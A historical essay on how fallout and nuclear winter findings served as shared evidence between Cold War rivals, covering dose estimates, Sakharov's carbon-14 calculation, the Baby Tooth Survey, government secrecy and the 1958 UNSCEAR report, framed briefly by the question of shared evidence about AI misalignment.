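# Fallout and nuclear winter as shared evidence between Cold War rivals

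## Nuclear weapons, shared evidence and how to judge its effect

Twice during the Cold War, scientists in the two main nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, reported that nuclear weapons endangered everyone, including the people of the country that exploded them. In the 1950s the danger was fallout, the radioactive material that comes down after a nuclear explosion, near the site or across the world. In the 1980s it was nuclear winter, the severe cooling and darkness that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war might cause. Arms treaties followed both findings within a decade. Historians disagree about how much the science contributed to the treaties, and the question now interests people who ask whether rival states would change course if they shared evidence of AI misalignment, the pursuit by an AI system of aims that its developers or users did not intend.

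### What a nuclear test releases

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. More powerful weapons add fusion, in which a fission bomb forces forms of hydrogen to combine. Each atom that splits leaves two fragments, called fission products. There are more than 900 kinds, according to *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a study by two US health agencies. Most decay within minutes, and only 165 of the radioactive ones have a half-life (the time in which half of a substance decays) of more than an hour. Splitting 52 grams of plutonium releases about one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, so the amount of fission products depends on the total fission energy released and hardly at all on the number of tests.

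A fission product's half-life largely determines what kind of danger it poses. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, according to the EPA's *Radioactive Fallout From Nuclear Weapons Testing*, so it does its harm in the first weeks. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, and the body takes it up in place of calcium, so it collects in bones and teeth. An explosion also scatters unspent bomb fuel, and its neutrons make nearby soil, water and air radioactive.

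In an atmospheric test, the fireball vaporizes everything inside it, then rises and cools, and the vapor condenses into particles. Large particles settle nearby. Rain washes others out of the lowest ten kilometers of the atmosphere, sometimes many miles downwind. Big explosions push debris into the stratosphere, where it circles the world for years before falling. People breathe it in, or eat the meat of animals that swallowed it while grazing. A Soviet test could therefore put strontium-90 into both American and Soviet food. *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons* gives a United Nations count of 543 atmospheric tests with a total yield of about 440 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The Soviet Union accounted for 247 of those megatons and the United States for about 154.

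Underground tests release far less fallout because rock traps nearly all of the debris. The Office of Technology Assessment told the US Congress in *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989) that all American underground tests from 1971 to 1988 together released about 54,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity), while a single one-kiloton explosion above ground would release about 10 million. Containment sometimes failed badly, as when the Baneberry test of 1970 vented 6.7 million curies. Still, a country that moved its tests underground could eliminate almost all its fallout and keep developing weapons, so evidence about fallout was a much weaker argument against testing in general than against testing in the open air.

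### Deterrence and verification

Both countries justified their arsenals by deterrence, which means discouraging an enemy from attacking by making the likely harm to it outweigh any gain. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a synopsis of the views of Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, describes the core of deterrence as "a clear and unmistakable ability to destroy the attacker as a viable society". That ability had to survive a surprise attack, and the threat to use it had to be believable. Evidence that a country's weapons would hurt its own people was therefore awkward for the officials who had to make the threat.

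Deterrence does not rule out agreements to limit arms, but such agreements are scarce. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mostly to the problem of verification, or checking that the other side is keeping to the treaty. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learn how to attack it. In a 1951 report they quote, the CIA recognized that freer inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. This problem disappears when a state can monitor its rival from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in open yards, but never aircraft, because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

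Coe and Vaynman also state the problem as a model, in which one state has a reason to arm in secret. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt by its own means. S is the value the deal creates for the two sides together, G is what the cheat gains by ending up armed, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheat can lose, and the right side is what a cheat can expect to gain.

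The model covers arms in general, but evidence of a common danger fits into it. If a forbidden activity harms the country that carries it out, k goes up. If stopping the activity spares both populations, S goes up. Both changes make a deal easier to keep, but neither affects τ. If τ is low and G is large, the deal may still fail, however frightened both sides are.

### The two cases in outline

In March 1954 the American test Castle Bravo spread heavy fallout across part of the Pacific. Talks on ending tests began in May 1955, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Later that year the United Nations set up its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), with Soviet and Western members, which issued its first report in 1958. Testing peaked again in 1961 and 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962. On August 5, 1963 the United States,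 Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The nuclear winter case began in 1982 with a first paper on smoke from the fires of a nuclear war. In December 1983 the journal *Science* published the TTAPS study, named after Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. Soviet and American scientists discussed the subject in Washington that month. The US Defense Department gave its own account in March 1985, and by 1986 some American scientists were publishing milder estimates. The INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, followed in 1987, and START I, which cut long-range arsenals, followed in 1991.

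### Three ways for rivals to hold the same evidence

Two governments can each know of a danger and keep quiet about it, or they can both accept it in public. Scientists from both sides can also write and approve a single report on it, called a joint assessment. The theory of knowledge gives reasons to treat the differences between these cases as more than matters of protocol.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes a fact that everyone knows from a fact that everyone also knows everyone knows, and so on. Students may each have heard that the teacher will be late, and each may think that nobody else has. Once one of them says it aloud, that uncertainty is gone. In another example, two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that somebody is messy, but neither wipes her face. The cook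 then announces that at least one face is messy and keeps ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped. At the first ring, neither does. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at once, so her own must be messy too. Both wipe at the second ring, so the announcement changed what they did even though they already knew the fact it stated.

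A government that privately knows its tests are harming its people is like the diners before the announcement. It cannot tell whether its rival sees the same reason to stop, and it may take the rival's call for a ban as propaganda. Public acceptance on both sides removes some of that doubt, but not all, because a government can endorse a finding mainly to embarrass its opponent. Here, shared evidence means a finding about a common danger that both rivals accept and that each knows the other accepts. Confidential talks between governments could establish it as well as speeches could.

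A joint assessment requires more agreement on substance, because the two sides have to settle on numbers and wording. Afterwards, neither can easily dismiss the result as the other's invention. But scientists write the assessment, and their governments may ignore it. Signatures from both sides also do not amount to independent confirmation. That requires agreement between results that do not rest on the same data, models or assumptions, since two teams that run the same computer model will share its mistakes.

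### Why a common danger may leave a rivalry as it was

The hopeful argument is that each side wants more of most weapons because those weapons hurt only the enemy, but a weapon that also hurts its owner is worth less to the owner. If both sides see this, both should want less of such a weapon.

An example with invented numbers shows where the argument can fail. Suppose that continuing to test gives a country a military advantage worth 3 and sets its rival back by 3, and that each country's tests do 1 unit of fallout harm to both. If both stop, each scores 0. If one continues alone, it scores 2 and the other scores −4. If both continue, the advantages cancel and each scores −2. Each country scores higher by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. If the harm is 4 instead of 1, each country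 does better by stopping whatever its rival does, and no treaty is necessary. If the harm rises above 1 but stays below 3, the two countries gain more from stopping together, but each still does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Evidence of greater harm in that range therefore strengthens the case for a treaty that each side can verify.

Rivals can also fail to cooperate when they understand each other perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. They don't cooperate because each correctly predicts what the other will do. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once her neighbor's crop is in, so she gives none, and both lose part of their corn.

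If catastrophe strikes only beyond a certain threshold, restraint can serve each side's own interest, provided that the other side also holds back. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, argues that treaties can easily coordinate countries in this situation if they know where the threshold lies and if avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. When its location is uncertain, coordination usually fails. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that tested this. Groups of ten people had to buy enough poker chips between them to avert a loss of €15 each. When the players knew that the target was 150 chips, 80% of groups averted the loss. That fell to 40% when the target lay somewhere between 145 and 155, and to zero when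 it lay between 140 and 160.

The volunteers played for a few euros and none gained by another player's ruin, so their situation was very different from that of rival nuclear powers. Still, the result suggests that a warning of shared danger motivates people less than one that also identifies the threshold where the danger begins. Fallout has no such threshold, on the usual assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose. Some early accounts of nuclear winter included one, but only as a rough estimate.

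States can also adapt to a danger while continuing to compete, as they did when they moved nuclear tests underground to limit fallout. In *Nuclear winter*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Romero (1984) asked what planners would do if they believed the science, without judging whether it was right. Romero expected them to abandon direct attacks on cities, fight smaller and longer campaigns, and eventually develop low-yield warheads that burrow into the ground, which might let a country wage nuclear war without setting off the cooling.

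Accepting the finding also had drawbacks. Another RAND paper, *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (Gertler, 1985), pointed out that it gave America's NATO allies one more reason to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. People drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence, depending largely on their existing views. According to NTI's *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023), some in the US defense community feared that deterrence would lose credibility, while other policymakers thought the prospect of nuclear winter so dreadful that deterrence needed strengthening.

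### Five questions for each case

Since a common danger might or might not move a rivalry, each case needs the same examination.

1. Did both governments accept the finding? Agreement among scientists is not enough, and a government may accept that a danger exists while disputing its size.
2. Did each know that the other did? Diplomatic exchanges and intelligence reports are the places to look.
3. Do records show leaders using it when they decided? Minutes and letters from the time count for more than memoirs, because citing science afterwards is flattering.
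4. Did conduct change in the way the finding implied? Fallout called for an end to tests in the open air. Nuclear winter called for far fewer weapons, or for different targets.
5. Would other causes have produced the same result?

The hardest part of judging the effect of shared evidence is separating it from other causes, and the order of events helps little. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) lists fear of fallout, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and the wish to stop more countries from getting the bomb. All three came before the treaty of August 1963, so its date fits any of them. For the INF Treaty, Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation that doesn't involve climate science, which is that the two sides found a form of inspection both thought safe. Influence can also run from policy to science, when leaders who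 already want a treaty promote the science that supports it.

Official statements of purpose are of limited help. The text of the 1963 treaty, which the National Archives reproduce, mentions a desire to end radioactive contamination. But it also says the parties' "principal aim" is general and complete disarmament, and few historians would use that to explain why they signed.

Missing records can also make experts' influence look smaller than it was. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that a community of American experts shaped what leaders expected of nuclear war and how they thought about controlling it. Such influence works over years and may not appear in the minutes of the meeting where leaders made the decision.

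Judging the finding's effect means asking whether a treaty of that form would have come at about that time without it. The form itself may not settle this, because a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water could be explained by either fear of fallout or the need for verification alone. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, all sides agreed that they could detect violations in those places with the systems they already had.

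## How fallout was measured and turned into estimates of harm, 1954–1963

Fallout became a worldwide political issue after the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on March 1, 1954. The test, Castle Bravo, took place on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States administered for the United Nations. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* estimates that the explosion vaporized some ten million tons of sand, coral and water. Some of this came down as radioactive ash on inhabited islands. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off a bomb more than three times as powerful, but it did much less local harm because its fireball never touched the ground.

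Modern estimates give radiation doses in sieverts, which account for how much each kind of radiation damages the body. Scientists of the 1950s used roentgens and rads, and for most fallout radiation about 100 of either make one sievert. People receive about 4 rads from natural sources over 30 years. The people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, received 44 times that much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 1957 review, *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing*. American forces evacuated 236 islanders but took two days to reach Rongelap and Utirik. By then the islanders had also breathed and swallowed fallout. Simon, Bouville and colleagues, in *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands*, calculate that adults on those islands received between 2 and more than 50 rads to the bone marrow and stomach from this material, compared with less than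 1 in the southern atolls.

The test became public because of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was fishing 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger zone. Its 23 crew members reached port on March 14 with radiation sickness. The National Security Archive reports that later research put their dose at 290 roentgens, when the limit for American test personnel was 3.9. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver disease that radiation may have made worse. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built American nuclear weapons and measured their fallout. He claimed the boat had been inside the zone, and the government blamed a shift in the wind for the fallout on the islands.

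### Strontium-90 and carbon-14

The islanders and the fishermen showed the effects of a high dose. Everyone else was receiving far smaller doses, mostly from long-lived debris that came down from the stratosphere. Rain brings the strontium-90 in this debris to the ground, where plants take it up. Cows eat the plants and pass some of it into their milk, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones, where it irradiates the bone and marrow for years and can cause bone cancer or leukemia.

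Because strontium travels with calcium, scientists measured the ratio of the two at each step from soil to bone. The Federation of American Scientists reported that milk has about a seventh as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as the plants a cow eats, because the cow's body favors calcium. People who got their calcium from vegetables would therefore accumulate about twice as much strontium-90 as the average American. Soil made a larger difference. In parts of Wales the ground held so little calcium that people who lived on local food would build up 40 times the average, and bones from sheep on such land confirmed the effect. The step from food to human bone was very uncertain. Within a single year, qualified scientists' estimates of the ratio in bone ranged from the same as in food to an eighth of it.

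American and British scientists also measured strontium-90 in about 600 bone samples from autopsies in late 1955 and early 1956. On average, it added about 1/400 to the natural radiation dose. The addition was about 1/125 for children in the northern hemisphere and one-fifth in the worst sample, from Vancouver. The Federation expected the average addition to peak around 1970 at roughly a tenth of the natural dose if all testing stopped, and to reach about half the natural dose by 2000 if testing continued at the same rate.

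Carbon-14 reaches more of the body than strontium-90. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike nitrogen in the air and turn it into carbon-14, which forms carbon dioxide. Plants absorb the gas and animals eat the plants, so carbon-14 ends up in every living cell. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) reports that all the atmospheric tests together raised the natural amount by only about 2%. But carbon-14's half-life is about 5,700 years, so people will receive 90% of the dose after 2050.

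### From dose to deaths

The linear no-threshold model turns such doses into estimates of harm. It assumes that risk is proportional to dose, with no dose so small that it is harmless. If *r* is the risk of death per sievert and *d* is the dose to each person, then

expected deaths = *r* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

The sum in brackets is the collective dose, in person-sieverts. On this assumption, the number of deaths depends only on that sum, so a thousand people who receive 1 millisievert each will suffer as many deaths as one hundred who receive 10 each.

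Suppose that fallout gives 1 millisievert to each of 3 billion people, about the world's population in 1960. The collective dose is 3 million person-sieverts. At a modern risk estimate of 5% per sievert, 150,000 people would die. But each person's risk is only 1 in 20,000, and the dose is about what people receive from natural sources in nine months. An official who wanted to go on testing could truthfully quote the individual risk, while an opponent could truthfully quote the number of deaths.

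In 1957, a committee of the Federation of American Scientists deliberately drew two contrasting conclusions from one estimate of the genetic dose, to explain why scientists seemed to disagree about fallout. It concluded that continued testing would add about a thirtieth to natural radiation, as much as moving to a house 1,000 feet higher up. It also concluded that the bombs already exploded would kill at least thousands of people, more likely tens of thousands and perhaps hundreds of thousands. The committee thought it was an oversimplification to call fallout either "negligible" or "alarming". It wanted governments to give fallout moderate weight and to decide about testing mainly on other grounds.

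Both ways of putting it assume proportionality, and the evidence for that varied by type of harm. It was strongest for mutations, since a single ionization (the removal of an electron from a molecule) can alter a gene, and geneticists agreed that no dose was too small to have some effect. Leukemia rates rose roughly in line with dose among survivors of the atomic bombs and patients treated with X-rays for a spinal disease, but these people had received far more radiation than fallout was delivering. For bone cancer, the main human evidence was 44 adults whom doctors had given radium decades earlier. Only one of them had a bone cancer for which anyone could estimate the dose, and that dose was about 1,000 times the natural level. Some scientists thought the animal experiments supported proportionality, while others thought there was probably a threshold. If there is a threshold and it is well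 above the combined dose from nature and fallout, the 150,000 deaths in the example become zero.

Counting cases could not settle the matter. If a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, an extra risk of 1 in 20,000 raises the proportion from 20% to 20.005%. To distinguish that increase from chance, a researcher would need to compare two groups of about 500 million people each, alike in everything except their exposure to fallout.

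### The national reviews of 1956

Britain and the United States had each asked senior scientists to review the evidence. The British Medical Research Council published its report on June 12, 1956, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1956). The National Academy of Sciences (1956) prepared its press release for the next morning's newspapers, warning that radiation from any source is harmful to life.

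The two reviews reached similar conclusions. Both groups put the dose that would double the natural mutation rate at probably 30 to 80 roentgens, and in 1958 a British minister told Parliament that newer data still fitted that range (Hansard, 1958). The British committee thought that the population's exposure should not exceed twice the natural background and perhaps should stay well below that level. The American geneticists proposed a limit of 10 roentgens from artificial sources by the age of 30, which is much the same, since natural sources supply about 4 in that time. Both committees also found that medical X-rays gave people far more radiation than fallout did. The Americans estimated about 3 roentgens from X-rays, compared with about 0.1 from 30 years of testing at the recent rate, though the fallout figure could be wrong by a factor of five either way.

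The agreement between the two reports was not independent confirmation, because both came from allied countries and relied on much the same small set of experiments on flies and mice. No Soviet scientist had signed either report, and UNSCEAR's first report was still two years away.

Both sides also drew on the British review in a Commons debate that July (Hansard, 1956). The Labour member Edith Summerskill read out the committee's warning about strontium-90. The committee expected no detectable harm at present levels, but thought that heavier testing might raise them to levels that could injure a small number of people within the lifetime of some then living. The Conservative Richard Fort replied, citing the same report, that the highest levels yet found in human bone were about a thousandth of the limit for people exposed at work. Another Labour member, Barnett Stross, pointed out that the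 committee thought children's bones were about ten times as sensitive.

Officials in both countries accepted the reviews without changing policy. In July 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) described both reviews to Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, as "competent, well written reports". The State Department sent its *Critique of the Report of the National Academy of Sciences* (1956) to every American embassy. The following year the British prime minister told Parliament that all reliable evidence confirmed the British report, according to Hansard's *Nuclear explosions radiation hazards*. A member replied that some of the report's signatories thought newer American data showed strontium in growing children's bones rising toward a dangerous level, even without further tests.

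Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, criticize the American geneticists' report to the public, citing letters by four panel members as evidence that a third party wrote it. Calabrese is a long-standing critic of the linear no-threshold model. Who wrote the report matters for judging how candid the panel was with its readers, but it is not evidence about whether mutations rise in proportion to dose.

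### Sakharov's calculation

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, made the best-known Soviet estimate to rebut the American idea of a "clean" bomb. Edward Teller, his American counterpart, had told Eisenhower that further tests would lead to such bombs, which would get nearly all their energy from fusion and so make few fission products. In December 1957 Sakharov's colleague O. I. Leipunskii objected that clean bombs would still release neutrons, which would make carbon-14.

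Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, worked out how many people the carbon-14 from nuclear explosions would harm. He first showed that fission and fusion release about the same number of neutrons for the same energy, roughly 2.25 × 10²⁶ per megaton, so a clean bomb would make about as much carbon-14 as a dirty one of the same yield.

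He then estimated how much of this carbon would decay inside people over thousands of years. He used natural carbon-14 as a guide, which avoided having to model the air and the oceans. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14 at a known rate, and a gram of carbon in living things shows a known number of decays per second. Dividing the decay rate per gram by the production rate gives the number of decays each new atom will eventually contribute per gram of carbon, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. From this he calculated a dose of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgens per megaton, summed over all future time.

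For the harm per roentgen, he started from the 2% of births that he took to involve hereditary disease. He attributed 5% of those cases to natural radiation, which he put at 10 roentgens over a lifetime. That gives 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or 1 case per 10,000 people per roentgen. He tripled this to allow for cancer and for possible damage to immunity and lifespan. Finally, he assumed that the world's population would average 30 billion while the carbon decayed. Multiplying these gives

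7.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 3 × 10⁻⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6,700 victims per megaton

Sakharov rounded during his calculation and published an estimate of 6,600 victims per megaton, spread over about 8,000 years. Adding the long-lived fission products strontium-90 and cesium-137 brought the total to about 10,000 per megaton, or 500,000 for the 50 megatons he assumed all countries had tested by then. He did not separate illnesses from deaths.

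Much of this was guesswork, and later estimates differ from his on almost every point. The figures on the right come from von Hippel, who took them mainly from UNSCEAR and a 2006 US National Academies report.

| Quantity | Sakharov | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World population while the carbon-14 decays | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Risk of cancer per sievert | 1–2% | 5–20%, about half of them fatal |
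| Risk of hereditary disease per sievert | 1% | 0.3–0.47% in the first generation |
| Atmospheric tests so far | 50 megatons | about 95 megatons by the end of 1957 |

His errors happen to offset one another. Scaled up to the 440 megatons that all countries eventually tested in the atmosphere, his carbon-14 figure comes to about 3 million victims, which is within the modern range of 1.3 to 5.2 million. Hereditary disease, which worried people most in the 1950s, now looks like the smaller part of the harm. Researchers studying the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have not demonstrated any genetic damage from radiation.

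Sakharov also disputed comparisons that made fallout sound trivial. He answered the argument that cosmic rays deliver more radiation than tests by saying that the two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's death rate, and nobody thought this made war normal. He was most troubled that nobody could ever prove that a particular death came from a test, and that future generations could not defend themselves.

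An American chemist, Linus Pauling, published a similar calculation a few months later. He estimated that the carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause gross physical or mental defects in 55,000 children and a larger number of stillbirths and early deaths. The Soviet and American scientists reached comparable conclusions in the same year, but both assumed that harm was proportional to dose, and Sakharov took his data on the carbon cycle from American publications. The two papers also did not become shared evidence between governments. According to von Hippel, Sakharov's paper received no public notice in the West, although the US government was having the journal translated. When Sakharov argued to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that some of the planned tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev overruled him.

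### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed that every country should collect children's milk teeth and measure their radioactivity. A citizens' group in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, started doing so that December with scientists from Washington University. In their booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, the organizers called the teeth that children were then shedding "an irreplaceable source of scientific information". A milk tooth takes up most of its strontium-90 late in pregnancy and in early infancy, so it records fallout from around the time of the child's birth.

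Schools, churches, libraries and dentists handed out forms, and parents sent in each tooth with details about the child. Every donor got a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The survey had collected 320,000 teeth by the time it ended in 1970, according to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021). A single tooth held too little strontium-90 to measure accurately, so volunteers sorted the teeth by type, place, date of birth, and whether the child had been bottle-fed or breast-fed. The laboratory then crushed each group together and measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. The US Public Health Service paid much of the cost. Its grants began in 1959, but the laboratory at Washington University did not open until 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

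Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published its first results in *Science* in late 1961. She reported that incisors from bottle-fed children born in the second half of 1951 had 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. Incisors from those born in the second half of 1954 had 0.588, about three times as much. In 1963 the chemist Harold Rosenthal reported a sevenfold rise in strontium-90 between children born in 1951 and those born in 1957.

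These rises were large, but the doses were still small. By the conversion Sakharov used for bone, 0.588 picocuries per gram gives about 1.5 thousandths of a roentgen a year, around 1% of the natural dose to bone. The survey showed that fallout was getting into American children in increasing amounts, but it did not measure harm.

Popular accounts often quote a much bigger increase. Mangano (2011), in *Incisors in the heartland*, says that St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and Rosenthal later put the rise at 20- to 80-fold. Nobody could have known this when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. Nor could anyone have known how strontium-90 would fall after large-scale atmospheric testing ended, which Mangano, Gaus and colleagues (2023) describe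 in *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths*. Knox (2025), in *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States*, credits evidence of this type with convincing leaders to sign the treaty, but they had only the early measurements.

Attempts to link the teeth to disease came much later. In 2001 Washington University found tens of thousands of untested teeth in storage and gave them to a group that Mangano directs. The group compared 20 incisors from men who had died of cancer by age 50 with 40 from healthy men, and found more than twice as much strontium-90 in the teeth of the men who had died. The samples were very small, and Mangano calls the work inconclusive.

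### What governments withheld

The St. Louis group publicized its collection partly because the AEC had hidden its own. According to Alvarez and Mangano, a secret AEC program called Project Sunshine gathered more than 1,500 samples of human tissue, many from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. The commission's scientists published measurements of strontium-90 in bone, which the Federation of American Scientists relied on in 1957, but the commission hid how it had obtained the bones.

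The US government was more secretive about Castle Bravo. The National Security Archive reports that American specialists who went to Japan to help with the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew refused, on security grounds, to tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. Its composition soon became public anyway, because Japan had no atomic secrecy law. In May 1954 the AEC's medical staff thought it unwise to assume that all the fishermen would recover, and the commission asked the congressional committee that received this assessment to keep it quiet. When a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna among its imports from Japan, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

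The most serious omission may have been iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. In November 1954 John Bugher, who directed the AEC's biology and medicine division, privately told the commission's advisers that iodine from that spring's Pacific tests had turned up in thyroids across the United States. He estimated an average thyroid dose of about 1 rad for the whole population and cautioned against using milk from heavily contaminated areas. Public debate continued to focus on strontium-90 and genetic damage. Three years later the Federation of American Scientists still listed those as the main worldwide dangers and knew of no comparable one, though it added that the data were too limited to be certain. In 1999 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests alone had caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans who were under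 20 when exposed.

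## What Soviet and Western scientists agreed on in 1958

Only Western scientists signed the national reviews of 1956. In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western scientists jointly approved two reports less than ten weeks apart. In June, UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, completed its first report on how much radiation people were receiving and what harm it might do. In August, a conference in Geneva reported on how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban.

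### How UNSCEAR pooled its measurements

The United States proposed UNSCEAR in 1955, and other governments backed it for their own reasons. The United Nations' *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955) records that an Australian delegate saw no cause for alarm yet, but wanted measurements that later generations could compare with their own. Poland's delegate accused the Americans of trying to reassure the public. He thought research would protect nobody unless governments also agreed to stop testing, but he still supported the committee. India objected that the draft would bar the committee from using data from outside the UN's member states, which in practice excluded mainland China.

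The General Assembly founded the committee on December 3, 1955, and it held its first full session in March 1956, according to the IAEA's *UNSCEAR*. Its 15 members were Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt (by 1958 part of the United Arab Republic), France, India, Japan, Mexico, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States. Only Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union were communist, so the Soviet side could not win a vote by itself.

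Governments and international agencies sent in their measurements, and the scientists combined them. The United States had helped to set up 94 monitoring stations in 14 countries, analyzed some 25,000 samples and supplied about a fifth of the scientific papers, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958), the record of a debate on the finished report. India's delegate complained that a few countries had provided most of the data and that the data were far too sparse for reliable world averages. Countries also disagreed considerably about how much strontium-90 had fallen between 10 and 50 degrees north, where much of the world's population lives.

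The American delegate pointed out that the report's dose figures closely matched those of the US National Academy of Sciences in 1956. Both sets of figures drew on much of the same evidence, so the match was only partly independent confirmation, and the new report mainly added Soviet approval.

### What the report said about harm

According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, an August 1958 newspaper account, the committee concluded that even the smallest doses were liable to cause genetic harm, and perhaps harm to the exposed person as well. It warned that a slow rise in radioactivity could injure many people before anyone could trace the injuries to radiation. It said that its estimates might be too high or too low, and that only more research would show which.

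AALCO, an organization through which Asian and African governments consult on international law, reprinted passages in which the committee explained these doubts. Scientists assumed that genetic damage accumulates in proportion to dose, but had tested this only at fairly high doses and mostly in other species. Published death rates suggested that American radiologists died younger than other doctors, but British studies found no such effect. The committee also thought that extra mutations might slightly lower the intelligence or lifespan of most people in a population, but said nobody could yet estimate by how much. AALCO's lawyers later used the scientific evidence to argue that a country whose tests harmed people abroad was legally responsible for the damage, even if it sincerely believed it was testing in self-defense.

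The members did not agree on a total number of victims. The United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a working paper by UN staff and some of the committee's experts, shows why that was hard. It takes 16 steps to get from the strontium-90 that tests put into the stratosphere to the dose in people's bone marrow. It assumes, for instance, that a tenth of the strontium in the stratosphere comes down each year, though published estimates ranged from 7% to 20%. It then adds up all the radiation that one year of tests would ever deliver, which it calls the dose commitment.

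A year of tests at the average rate of 1954 to 1958 gave a dose commitment to the marrow of 0.012 rem for people on a milk diet and 0.073 rem for people on a rice diet (for fallout, a rem is about the same as a rad). The dose was lower with milk because cows filter out part of the strontium they eat. On the linear no-threshold model, that year's tests would eventually cause 820 cases of leukemia if everyone in the world had the milk diet and 4,920 if everyone had the rice diet. A year of natural radiation would cause 6,800. If there was a threshold, the number of cases depended on how many people exceeded it, and the scientists gave no figure.

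Their estimate of genetic harm was even less certain. They imagined a population in which everyone has children at 30 and dies at 70, so that three-sevenths of the people alive have yet to reproduce. If *f* is the share of births that natural mutations already affect and *D* is the dose that would double the mutation rate, then

cases per person per rem = (3/7) × *f* / *D*

The paper estimates *f* at 1% to 4% and *D* at 10 to 100 rem. The most favorable combination gives 43 cases for each rem received by a million people, and the least favorable gives 1,710, a fortyfold difference. The paper presents these results only as numbers that existing knowledge could not rule out, not as likely values. The committee released the paper as useful to specialists but said it had not had time to accept it.

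The wide ranges in the committee's estimates let each government choose the figures it liked. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, sent by the American mission to the UN in May 1958, quotes a draft of the committee's report. Under the draft's most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing would cause between 9,000 and 320,000 cases a year of leukemia, bone tumors and major genetic defects combined. That December the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, told the General Assembly's First Committee that the report implied 3,750,000 cases in a single generation. Over 30 years, that averages 125,000 a year, well within the draft's range. The American delegate gave no casualty figures and quoted the committee's warning about wide margins of uncertainty.

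### The votes on stopping tests

The Soviet Union proposed that the report call for an "immediate cessation" of nuclear tests. The proposal lost by 10 votes to 3. Only Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic voted with the Soviet Union, while India and Belgium abstained. The Soviet government gave up little by proposing this at the time, because it had announced a halt to its own tests in March, while the United States was in the middle of a large series.

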